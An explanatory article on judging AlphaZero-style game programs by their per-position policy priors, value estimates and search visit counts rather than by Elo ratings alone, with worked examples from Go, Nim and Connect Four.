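# Evaluating game-playing agents position by position: what policy, value and search outputs reveal that ratings hide

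## What a game-playing program reports about one position

Researchers usually compare programs that play board games such as chess and Go by counting their wins against one another. The programs also produce numbers for each position they analyze: a probability for each legal move, an estimate of who is winning, and a record of which moves took up the program's calculation. Researchers can check these numbers for a single position if someone knows the right answer. Unlike a count of wins, the numbers can reveal whether a program favored a strong move immediately or only after long calculation, and whether it wins games despite misjudging positions.

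The best-known number of this sort is 1 in 10,000, which Google, in an account written just after the match, gave as the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee, the winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took move 37 for a mistake, and that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. David Silver, the program's lead researcher, says in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised AlphaGo's makers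 too.

That figure is a forecast of what people would play. Google attributes it only to "our data", but AlphaGo contained a network that DeepMind had trained to predict the moves of strong human players, and this is the kind of number such a network produces. It does not measure how good the move is. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, later shortened the claim to "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which omits the human player and makes the number look like AlphaGo's own low confidence in the move. Both accounts give the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. Two of the most admired moves of the match therefore had the same tiny probability, as a great many blunders would have. AlphaGo played move 37 because other numbers, produced by further calculation, outweighed that one.

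### The network's two outputs

A neural network can be thought of as a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples until the formula's output is close to the answers in the examples. For programs in the AlphaGo family, the input describes the board and the output has two parts.

A program such as AlphaGo produces two outputs for a position before any search. The *policy prior* gives a probability for each move, and the *value estimate* gives the expected result, usually from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (the player to move will win). AlphaGo used a separate network for each. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions kept out of the training, its most probable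 move matched the human's move 57.0% of the time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presents the successor, AlphaGo Zero, which uses one network for both outputs. That network returns one value and 362 probabilities, one for each point of the board and one for passing.

A program can play from the prior alone by choosing the move with the highest probability. This is called *raw network play*, and it requires only one pass through the formula. Move 37 could not have been chosen this way, because a move with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 cannot be the most probable of about 362 moves.

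### The search, and ten simulations by hand

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one *simulation* at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position, giving it a value and each of its moves a prior. The program then carries the value back up the path, updating each move's visit count and its *Q value*, which is the average of all the values found beneath that move. The number of simulations the program may run before choosing a move is its *search budget*. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds.

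At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the largest total

Q + U, where U = c × P × √N / (1 + n).

- Q is the move's Q value so far. AlphaGo Zero starts it at 0 for a move without visits.
- P is the move's policy prior.
- N is the number of simulations that have so far gone through any of the moves in this position.
- n is the number that have gone through this particular move.
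- c is a constant, chosen by the programmers, that sets the weight of U against Q.

U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior probability and few visits. It grows with √N while simulations go to other moves, and drops each time a simulation takes the move. Most choices therefore depend on the prior early in a search and on the Q values later.

An invented position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and c is 1. C is the best move, and the network returns high values for the positions that follow it. All values are from the perspective of the player choosing the move. Before the first simulation, N is 0 and all three totals are 0, so the tie goes to A, which has the highest prior.

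| Simulation | N before it | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move taken | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.14 | A | −0.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.17 | C | +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.60 | C | +0.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.67 | C | +0.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.66 | C | +0.6 |
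| 8 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.65 | C | +0.6 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.65 | C | +0.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.64 | C | +0.6 |

The search first selects C on the fourth simulation. A has had two visits, with values of −0.1 and −0.3, so its Q is −0.2. Its U is 0.60 × 1.732 / 3, or 0.35, which gives a total of 0.15. C has had no visits, so its Q is 0 and its U is 0.10 × 1.732 / 1, for a slightly higher total of 0.17. Once the network evaluates the position after C at +0.5, C's low prior hardly matters.

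After ten simulations, C has seven visits, A has two and B has one. The fraction of simulations through a move is its *visit share* (called the posterior probability in some papers). C's visit share is 70%, compared with its prior of 10%. At full strength, these programs play the move with the most visits, because a high Q can come from a single overly favorable evaluation, while a move gets many visits only if its Q stays high over repeated visits.

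Silver and colleagues published these outputs for a position from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, then the European champion. Their diagrams show the value of the position after each move, the Q values, the priors and the percentage of simulations through each move, and mark the highest of each. One set of Q values came from the value network and the other from *rollouts*, quick games that a weaker, faster policy plays to the end. (AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts.) The diagrams also show the most-visited line of play. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one the search had predicted, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the predicted reply.

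### Training on the program's own games

AlphaGo took its prior from people. AlphaGo Zero learned both outputs from *self-play*, that is, from games against itself, and began with a network that played at random. In every position of a self-play game the program runs a search and picks its move according to the visit shares. When the game is over, each position in it supplies two targets. The prior should have looked like the visit shares, and the value estimate should have matched the result of the game. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink

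(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the final result (+1 or −1 for the player to move), v is the value estimate, and the sum runs over the moves, each with its visit share π and its prior p. A small extra term keeps the adjustable numbers from growing too large. The squared part pulls the value towards the results that similar positions led to, and the sum pulls the prior towards the visit shares. In the example above, training would push C's prior up from 0.10 towards 0.70. The next search starts with the better prior and can spend its simulations deeper in the tree, which gives better visit shares to learn from. In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games. A new version of the network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the best version so far.

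With self-play training, a move's prior becomes a forecast of how much the program's own search will explore that move. Silver and colleagues compared two networks of the same design. The one trained on human games gave the highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the one trained by self-play, yet the self-play program was much stronger. A prior of 1 in 10,000 from AlphaGo Zero would be a forecast that its search will barely explore the move, which is far stronger evidence against the move than the prior given to move 37.

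The target for the value estimate is cruder, because every position in a game is labelled with the game's final result, even a winning position that the player then failed to win. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that such wrong labels are a particular problem early in training, when the network still plays badly. Self-play also trains the network only on positions that its own games reach. To widen that range, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move might be tried. Even so, most legal positions never turn up, and the network's outputs for them depend on how well it generalizes from the positions it was trained on.

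### Values and win probabilities

A value v can be converted into a chance of winning. If p is the chance of a win and the game has no draws, the expected result is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), which is 2p − 1. Setting this equal to v gives p = (v + 1)/2. Zhou and Riis list a value of −0.276 from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on the AlphaGo Zero design, beside a win probability of 36.2%, which matches the formula. In chess, "win probability" is imprecise because games can be drawn. A certain draw has the value 0, which the formula converts to 50%, though neither side will win.

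Papers differ on whose chances a value describes. The network normally evaluates a position from the perspective of the player to move. After White moves, it is Black's turn, so a value of +0.8 for the new position favors Black and enters White's Q as −0.8. Silver and colleagues show this sign change in their 2016 paper, but a table elsewhere may give every value from White's side, and a reader who misses the convention will mistake a correct evaluation for a gross error. The scale can also be misread, because the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues describes v as the probability that the current player wins, although the network's output ranges from −1 to 1.

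A "win probability" may also come from either the network or the search, and the label does not always make clear which. Zhou and Riis compare Leela Chess Zero with AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi, on one chess position. AlphaZero's prior put 29.77% on a move to d3 and only 10.21% on a move to d5, which its search came to prefer. The table's caption credits the value networks, but the win probability for the d5 move changes from 87.1% after 64 simulations to 83.1% after 256. A network run once on a position returns one number, which further search does not change, so these figures are averages from the search. Finding out what the network had learned requires the number from before the search began.

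### What an Elo rating averages over

An Elo rating is a number fitted to wins and losses in such a way that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. With 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. In the simplest version of the system, each game then moves A's rating by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a fixed step. With K at 32, a player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 24 points.

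Ratings forecast matches well. In a tournament at five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games, at 4,858. That 327-point gap implies an expected score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. It won 89 games in a separate 100-game match against AlphaGo Master, with two hours a side.

The same tournament included a player that used AlphaGo Zero's raw network without search. It was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui, and 2,130 points below the full program. Taken literally, the rating formula predicts that the player without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though both use the same network. The full program's rating measures the network and search combined, so a weaker network with a better search could have the same rating.

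A rating is an average over the opponents in the pool. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because self-play alone would have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. Zhou and Riis, who rated a program only against its own earlier versions, warn that such ratings are not comparable with those from another pool. Closely related programs may also share a weakness that none of them is likely to exploit.

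A rating is also an average over the positions that arise when those opponents begin from the normal starting position. A chess program could misplay a whole class of endings and lose no points if its games never reached them. Zhou and Riis call a player that gets the best result from the starting position a champion, and one that finds a best move in every legal position an expert. Winning games is evidence only that a player is a champion. A game of Go also lasts about 150 moves but adds a single result to the calculation, so a blunder that the opponent fails to punish doesn't lower the rating.

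### Where an error can lie

A program's bad move can come from a fault in the prior, the value estimate, or the search that combines them. Small changes to the three-move example produce each kind of fault.

If the network gives a good move too little prior probability, the search takes longer to try it. Suppose that A's values had all come back at +0.3. C, still unvisited, has a total of 0.10 × √N, which passes 0.3 only when N is above 9, so the delay is short. If C's prior were 0.001, the search would need more than 90,000 simulations before it first visited C, however good the move was, and a search limited to 1,600 simulations would never try it. The delay also depends on the values of the other moves. In the table, the search reached C at the fourth simulation because A and B had both returned poor values.

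A value error means that the network misjudges a position. If the first evaluation of C had returned −0.5 instead of +0.5, C's total would have fallen to −0.5 + 0.05 × √N. With A steady at −0.2, the search would not have returned to C until N had passed 36. A later visit goes one move deeper and may find better values there, so the search can correct a wrong value at one position. It is much less likely to do so when the network misjudges all the positions beneath a move in a similar way, because averaging similar errors does not cancel them out.

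The search can also fail when both outputs are reasonable. Q is an average, so one winning reply for the opponent among many harmless ones lowers it only a little at first. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, and nine leave the player at +0.5 while the tenth wins for the opponent. After one visit to each reply, Q is +0.35, although the true value of the move is −1. More simulations correct this, because the selection rule favours the opponent's best replies at the opponent's turn, but a small budget can run out first. If the winning reply has a tiny prior, the correction may take a very long time, and the fault then lies partly in the prior again, one move further down the tree.

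To separate these faults, an evaluator has to check the right move's prior, the network's value after that move, and the move's share of visits as the search budget grows, all from the same position. Zhou and Riis describe how a low prior draws simulations to worse moves and how a wrong value makes the search cut off a promising line too early. If the program still overlooks the right move with a very large budget, the position is a *blind spot*. The evaluator needs a *reference answer* from outside the program to know which move is right. Chess has tables of solved endings for positions with few pieces left. Go positions in the middle of a game usually have no such reference, and Hassabis's evidence for move 37 is that AlphaGo went on to win.

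## Nim: a rising rating and a network near chance

Nim suits position-by-position checking because a short calculation gives the reference answer for every position, however large the board. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three sizes of the game and tracked its rating and its network's accuracy. They released the study as a preprint in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2026. Riis describes such programs as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions" in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

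### The rules and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap among several. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position, whereas chess is *partisan* because only one player may move the white pieces. Nim has no draws, so the player to move is either winning or losing.

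To find out which, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. A column with an odd number of ones gives a 1, and a column with an even number gives a 0. The binary number that results is the *nim-sum*. The player to move loses against correct play if the nim-sum is 0, and can win otherwise. For five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, labelled a to e, the calculation is:

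| Heap | Counters | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones in the column | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 8 + 2 + 1, or 11, so the player to move can win. To leave an even number of 1s in every column, the player must flip one heap's digits in the 8s, 2s and 1s columns. In heap e, this turns 1001 into 0010, reducing nine counters to two. In any other heap, the same flip would add an 8 and make the heap larger, which the rules forbid. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from heap e, which Zhou and Riis write as e7.

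The method works because a move changes exactly one heap. If the nim-sum is 0, any move makes at least one column odd. If it is not 0, the player can make it 0 by reducing a heap that has a one in the leftmost odd column. A player who leaves a nim-sum of 0 once can do so after every reply, and eventually empties the board.

The Sprague–Grundy theorem states that every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. Zhou and Riis infer from this that trouble with Nim carries over to impartial games in general. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) qualifies that inference, noting that the equivalent heap can be very hard to compute and that some impartial games never require a player to combine many heaps.

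### A champion that cannot judge the board

Zhou and Riis illustrate the difference between a champion and an expert with a board that has one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1, for instance 100. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. Every later move removes exactly one of the 100 remaining counters, so the second player cannot change the result. A program that has memorized this opening move wins every game it starts, which makes it a champion of this board.

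When some of the single counters are missing, the winning move depends on whether the number left is even or odd, a property called *parity*. If it is even, the player should still take both counters from the heap of 2, but if it is odd, the player must take only one. An expert therefore has to know the parity. A program has almost no reason to learn it from games that start with the full board, because after the right opening move the later choices make no difference.

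### The program and its training

The program used an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Zhou and Riis chose it because an LSTM with suitable weights can compute parity exactly. The network had one shared layer with 128 units, followed by separate outputs for the prior and the value estimate. Larger networks made training less stable. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter removed, and a −1 between heaps.

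The five-heap starting board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. The search ran 50 simulations per move on five heaps, 60 on six and 100 on seven, in both training and evaluation. Each round of training used 100 self-play games. Zhou and Riis added random noise to the priors at the root during training, as in AlphaGo Zero, and switched it off for evaluation.

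There was no outside Nim program with a rating, so the researchers rated each new version against all its saved predecessors, with a starting rating of 1,000. They checked the networks separately, counting the prior as correct if its most probable move was a winning move by the nim-sum, and the value estimate as correct if it was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. The value estimate was checked on every position of the five-heap board and on 10,000 random positions on the larger boards.

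| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the game | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Self-play Elo rating | rises quickly | rises slowly | rises, then stalls after 420 rounds |
| Most probable move, against a random choice | far better | smaller advantage | about the same |
| Accuracy of the value estimate | about 90% | over 60% | near 50% |
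| Positions that are won for the player to move | 90.0% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

On seven heaps, the rating rose for hundreds of rounds while the prior and the value estimate both remained about as good as chance. This is possible because few moves remain near the end of a game, so even 100 simulations can follow most lines to the last counter. A version that handles those last few turns slightly better than its predecessors will beat them, though none of them can identify good moves on a full board. Zhou and Riis note that the program can play well towards the end of a game by exhaustive search.

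The last row of the table follows from the nim-sum. On five heaps, 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of 0, so a network that rated every position as won would be right 90% of the time. The trained network reached the same accuracy, but that figure does not show how many of the 384 lost positions it recognized. On six heaps, rating every position as won would be right 92.5% of the time. If the 10,000 positions were a random sample, the trained network did much worse than that.

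Training did not even teach the network that most positions are won, because the winner and the loser of a self-play game supply about equally many positions. Almost exactly half of the training labels are therefore wins, whatever proportion of positions is actually won. When both sides play badly, the labels carry little information about the positions, and the network can do no better than predict a value near 0 everywhere. Separate accuracies for won and lost positions would have been more informative than the single percentage.

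### A winning move visited once in 65,536 simulations

Judged by its play from the starting position of the five-heap game, the program looks very strong. The nim-sum is 9, and the only winning move is e9, which removes the largest heap. The trained network gives this move a prior of 97.9% and rates the resulting position at +0.97 for the player who made the move. In 10,000 simulations, the search tried only one other move.

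If the first player instead opens by taking two counters from heap d, the result is the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 worked out above. The program reaches this position only through that opening, which its network almost never recommends after training. There the network gives a prior of 97.4% to e8, which leaves a nim-sum of 3 and loses. Its value for the position after e8 is −0.99, which correctly rates the move as losing despite the high prior.

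Zhou and Riis tracked the share of visits that went to e7, the only winning move, as the search budget grew. They report percentages, which are easier to understand as numbers of visits. The second column of visits is for f10, the only winning move in a six-heap position with 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10 counters.

| Simulations | Visits to e7 (5 heaps) | Visits to f10 (6 heaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 3 |
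| 256 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | about 35,200 |
| 4,194,304 | 9 | about 4,157,000 |

The search visited e7 once, early on, and not again in the first four rows. The move's visit share falls from 1.56% to 0.0015% over those rows because the total number of visits grew a thousandfold, not because of a gradual drop in the program's evaluation of the move. The search visited e7 only eight more times in the following four million simulations.

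Only 2,880 positions can arise from this one, including itself. The largest search ran about 1,450 simulations per position. A simple program working backwards from the empty board would solve them all almost instantly, so the position's difficulty doesn't explain the failure.

### What held the search back

Zhou and Riis blame the policy network, which they describe as "obsessed" with e8. The prior is certainly bad, but it can't account for the frozen count alone, as their selection formula makes clear. They found that the usual constants for weighting the exploration bonus, from 1 to 3, worked poorly in Nim, and used a weight that grows with the search:

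U = P × √N / (1 + n) × [0.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)],

where P, N and n have the same meaning as in AlphaGo Zero's formula. The part in square brackets is 0.25 at the start, about 1.7 after 65,536 simulations and about 5.6 after 4,194,304.

Once e8 has about 1,000 visits, its exploration bonus is only about 0.01, despite its prior of 97.4%. Its Q value is close to −0.99, so any move with a moderately good Q would overtake it immediately. If untried moves start with a Q of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, they also score much higher than e8, and the search should try most of the 23 legal moves within a few dozen simulations. This fits the single early visit to e7, and the value returned from that visit is the important result.

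Zhou and Riis do not give the prior of e7 or the value of the position it leads to, but the visit counts allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the Q of the search's preferred move exceeds the Q of e7 by a constant amount, G. The search returns to e7 whenever the bonus for e7 exceeds G. For e7 to have nine visits after 4,194,304 simulations, its prior must be close to 0.0008 × G. At that ratio of prior to G, the second visit would come at about half a million simulations, which agrees with the single visit recorded at 65,536.

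Two Q values can differ by at most 2, so the prior of e7 was below about 0.17%. The four most probable moves, all losing, have 98.7% of the prior between them, and the other 19 average just under 0.07% each. If e7's prior equalled that average, G was about 0.8, and the search must have rated some losing move at −0.2 or better, when its true value is −1. The search may instead have correctly rated every other move as losing, with Q values near −0.99. In that case G was no more than 0.01, and the prior of e7 was at most about 1 in 100,000.

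The value estimates were also at fault in both cases. If the network had correctly evaluated the position after e7 as lost for the opponent, the first visit would have returned a value near +1, and the search would have gone straight back to the move unless it had also badly overrated a losing one. Most likely, the network evaluated the position as won for the opponent, as it would have done for most positions on this board, usually correctly. That would also explain why its values were accurate after the four losing moves that Zhou and Riis list, since each of them does leave the opponent with a win.

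This is an inference from visit counts. Zhou and Riis have published their trained networks with code for analyzing chosen positions, so anyone can check it directly by looking up the prior of e7 and the value of the position after it.

### A search that recovers, and one that never gets started

The network starts just as badly on the table's six-heap position, which has a nim-sum of 10. The only winning move is f10, which removes the last heap. The network's four most probable moves, f3, f2, f4 and f9, all lose. It correctly values the first three at −0.97 or lower, but it rates f9 at +0.62. That value is seriously wrong, because f9 leaves a nim-sum of 1 and gives the opponent five winning replies.

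In the first 1,024 simulations, f10 received few visits, much as e7 had. By 65,536 simulations, however, it had more than half of all visits, and in the largest search it had 99.1%. Zhou and Riis attribute this shift to accurate values for the positions after the other leading moves. The search probably also had to go deep enough to find the opponent's winning replies to f9.

The prior was also less lopsided, so the network's error did less damage. The top four moves received 77.6% of the probability, leaving an average of 1% each for the other 22, about 15 times as much as in the five-heap position. With the same gap in Q as in the estimate above, the search would return to a move with a 1% prior for a second visit after about 25,000 simulations instead of half a million.

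The network does well at the start of the six-heap game, giving 92.8% probability to b2, a winning move. Two other winning moves, d2 and f2, get less than 1% each, but this doesn't weaken the program's play because a player needs only one winning move.

On seven heaps, the network gives no move a high prior and predicts no clear winner. At the starting position, its most probable move has a prior of 4.4%, compared with about 2% if all 49 legal moves were equally likely. The four most probable moves all lose, and the network's values for the positions after them lie between −0.02 and +0.003. Such priors and values give a search almost no guidance until it reaches the end of the game, which can be dozens of moves away.

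The preprint's list of winning moves for this position mistakenly has e7 in place of e3. The nim-sum of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 is 15, so a winning move must flip all four binary digits of a heap. This turns 9 into 6, 11 into 4 or 13 into 2, so the winning moves are e3, f7 and g11. Taking seven counters from heap e leaves a nim-sum of 4, and the opponent wins. The label e7 is correct for the five-heap position, so the mistake may be a copying error. All the other moves that Zhou and Riis mark as winning or losing in their Nim positions agree with the nim-sum.

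After 4,194,304 simulations, f7 had 1.15% of the visits and g11 had 0.65%, both below an equal share, so the search had not settled on either. Zhou and Riis conclude that it recognized none of the winning moves, but their published figures do not establish this because they omit the visits to e3. The three moves they list account for only 2.2% of the total, so e3 could have received most of the rest, though the flat priors and values make that unlikely. The mistake does not affect the rating curves, and it would affect the accuracy curves only if the code that produced them contained the same error.

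The seven-heap figures also contain smaller inconsistencies that call for caution. The preprint gives f7 a visit share of 0.17% after 256 simulations, but the smallest possible nonzero share is one visit, or 0.39%. It also records one visit to g11 after 64 simulations and none after 256, which is impossible if the larger search continued the smaller one. The five-heap visit counts for e7 have no such inconsistencies.

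### How far parity explains the failure

Zhou and Riis argue that the networks fail because the nim-sum depends on parity. A single counter can change the answer. A chess player who sees most of the board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding one heap leaves a player with no information about the nim-sum. A network that has learned part of the pattern therefore gets little reward for it. The wrong labels of early self-play make this worse. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest proportion of wrong labels was enough to make a network's parity predictions no better than guessing.

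The way Zhou and Riis encoded the board strengthens the argument. The last binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of the total number of counters. With seven heaps and one symbol per counter, the network must find the parity of 49 symbols. They recount an experiment, based on a research question posed by OpenAI, in which an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings, all 50 symbols long. It succeeded when the strings varied in length from 1 to 50, apparently because it could learn from the short ones first. As in the failed case, the Nim program always received strings of the same length.

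With binary input, the last digit would have required the parity of only seven symbols, so some of the difficulty comes from the encoding and not from Nim itself. Riis acknowledges in his later paper that binary heap sizes make the learner's task easier.

The comparison between boards does not isolate the effect of parity, because other things change with the number of heaps. On the seven-heap board, 100 simulations allow only about two for each legal first move. When the priors are nearly equal and the values uninformative, the visit shares will also be nearly equal, and the network will learn little from training its prior to match them. AlphaGo Zero searched far more per move and trained on millions of games, while the Nim program played about 50,000 (500 rounds of 100 games). With a larger budget, the search might have found enough wins near the end of the game for the network to work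 backwards from them.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to separate the effects of self-play training from those of the networks. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate policy and value for each position. In the other, they used a partisan version of Nim whose winning strategy does not involve parity. They conclude that the main obstacle is the limit on what the networks can learn to represent, more than noisy labels or the distribution of positions.

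The lookup table is a good test of the training loop. If self-play can fill in a table correctly, its games contain enough information to master the board, and some of the failure must come from the networks. But handling parity is not the only way a table differs from a network. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, while updating a network changes its output for many positions. A table entry also cannot be learned until self-play reaches that position, so success on a board with 645,120 positions would not be evidence about boards too large to enumerate.

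Partisan Nim tests whether the network can handle heaps and counters when the underlying rule is different. But a partisan game usually offers rough guides to who is winning, such as which player has more moves in reserve, and mistakes may also matter less. A network that learns partisan Nim has therefore learned an easier game, and parity is only one of the reasons ordinary Nim is harder. Keeping ordinary Nim and changing only the encoding, from one symbol per counter to binary, could isolate parity better. So could training the same LSTM on correct nim-sum labels for the same positions.

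Zhou and Riis attribute only part of the difficulty to parity. They had expected trouble on boards with more than 50 heaps and were surprised to find it at seven, where they say computing the parity is still feasible. They write that learning the game is much harder than learning parity alone, because a poor prior misdirects the search, whose results then fail to improve the prior.

They also caution that one implementation's poor performance in a new game does not prove that the method is flawed, and that they did not test every combination of network and settings. They did not try Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that improves the prior more reliably from few simulations, or programs designed to solve games exactly. The experiments are good evidence that this program failed on seven heaps and that its rating gave little sign of how completely it failed, but they are weaker evidence about AlphaZero-style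 programs in general.

### Networks that do play Nim correctly

The mathematician Harvey Friedman proposed Nim as a challenge for AI in 2017. In correspondence that Friedman published, John Schulman suggested feeding the heaps to a recurrent network one at a time, and reported early experiments in which such a network learned the nim-sum from correct answers. Riis proposed a different remedy, showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. In the first version of *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), he argued that this recent history would in principle allow even limited AlphaZero-style networks to play optimally.

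Suppose a player has left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of 0. The opponent reduces the 5 to a 4, which changes only the last binary digit of that heap. The player can now restore the nim-sum to 0 by changing the same digit in another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to a 2. To find this reply, the player needs to compare the positions before and after the opponent's move, however many other heaps there are.

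A player given only the current position has to compute the nim-sum from scratch. Riis proves that a restricted type of network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this on boards of every size unless it grows impractically large. The proof uses a board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of at most 1, where choosing the winning move amounts to computing parity. The theorem applies to growing boards and simplified networks, so it does not explain why an ordinary LSTM failed on seven heaps. Riis also states that one failure at a fixed board size does not prove such an impossibility.

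He tested the idea on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with heap sizes written in binary. He generated a million examples in which one player had left a nim-sum of 0 and the opponent had replied at random. He then trained two networks to predict the winning moves. The network that saw only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of the test examples. The network that also saw the previous position reached 54% after 23 passes through the training data and more than 99.99% by the end of training.

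At the 54% stage, all but two of the network's 46,206 wrong moves were wrong only in the last binary digit of the change to the heap. The network had learned the upper three digits almost perfectly but needed many more passes to learn the fourth. The percentage alone would not have revealed this pattern, which suggests that a network can be close to a correct rule while still choosing the wrong move nearly half the time. Riis ran the comparison with one random seed and does not claim to know why the network learned the digits in that order.

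These networks learned from correct answers, and in every example the previous position had a nim-sum of 0. The method therefore does not give the first winning move from an arbitrary board. Riis also says he has not shown that self-play would discover the strategy.

A network can also play Nim perfectly without any training. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes one whose weights encode the known arithmetic for three heaps of up to seven counters. A complete search of the game, covering every legal reply by the opponent, confirmed that the network never loses from a winning position. Of the 512 positions, 63 are forced losses, where the network only has to make a legal move, and one is the empty board. Because the game is small enough to check in full, the search establishes expert play on this board, which a rating could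 at most have suggested.

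## Connect Four, Chomp and tic-tac-toe: checking whole games against a solver

Few games have a formula like Nim's for finding the right move, but if a game is small enough, a solver (a program that calculates every relevant line to the end) can grade each move of a complete game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, graded AlphaZero-style agents this way in Connect Four and Chomp. Because Chomp is impartial, like Nim, and Connect Four is partisan, testing both helps show whether the trouble extends beyond impartial games.

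### The games and their solvers

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid of six rows and seven columns. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to get four in a line wins. With perfect play, the player who starts wins.

Kong and colleagues used a solver written by Pascal Pons, which gives every legal move a score. A positive score means a forced win, zero a draw and a negative score a forced loss. The sooner the game ends in a win or loss, the further the score is from zero. Winning with one's last disc scores 1, winning with the disc before it scores 2, and so on. A move that doesn't end the game scores the negative of the opponent's best score in the resulting position.

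A move counts as correct only if no other move has a higher score. By this standard, a player who wins more slowly or loses sooner than necessary has made a mistake, even though the result stays the same. A looser standard counts a move as a mistake only if it changes the result.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with all the squares below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The solver gives each position a *Grundy number*, which is the size of the single Nim heap equivalent to it. This is the smallest whole number, including 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. As with the nim-sum, the player to move is losing if the number is 0, and a winning move leads to a position whose number is 0.

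On a 2-by-2 board, for example, the poisoned square alone has the number 0. Two squares in a line can lead only to that position, so they have the number 1. An L of three squares can lead only to two squares in a line, so its number is 0. The full board can lead to the L or to two squares in a line, so its number is 2. The winning move is to take the corner opposite the poison, because this leaves the L.

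Larger square boards have an equally simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poison, leaving a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. The position after the opening move is equivalent to Nim with two equal heaps. In its sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, Kong and colleagues' plain agent found the winning move on every turn that had one. The copying strategy does not work on other rectangles. According to the solver, only two of the 89 first moves that avoid the poison win on the 9-by-10 board, and only one of 109 wins on the 10-by-11 board.

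### Sixty games for each agent

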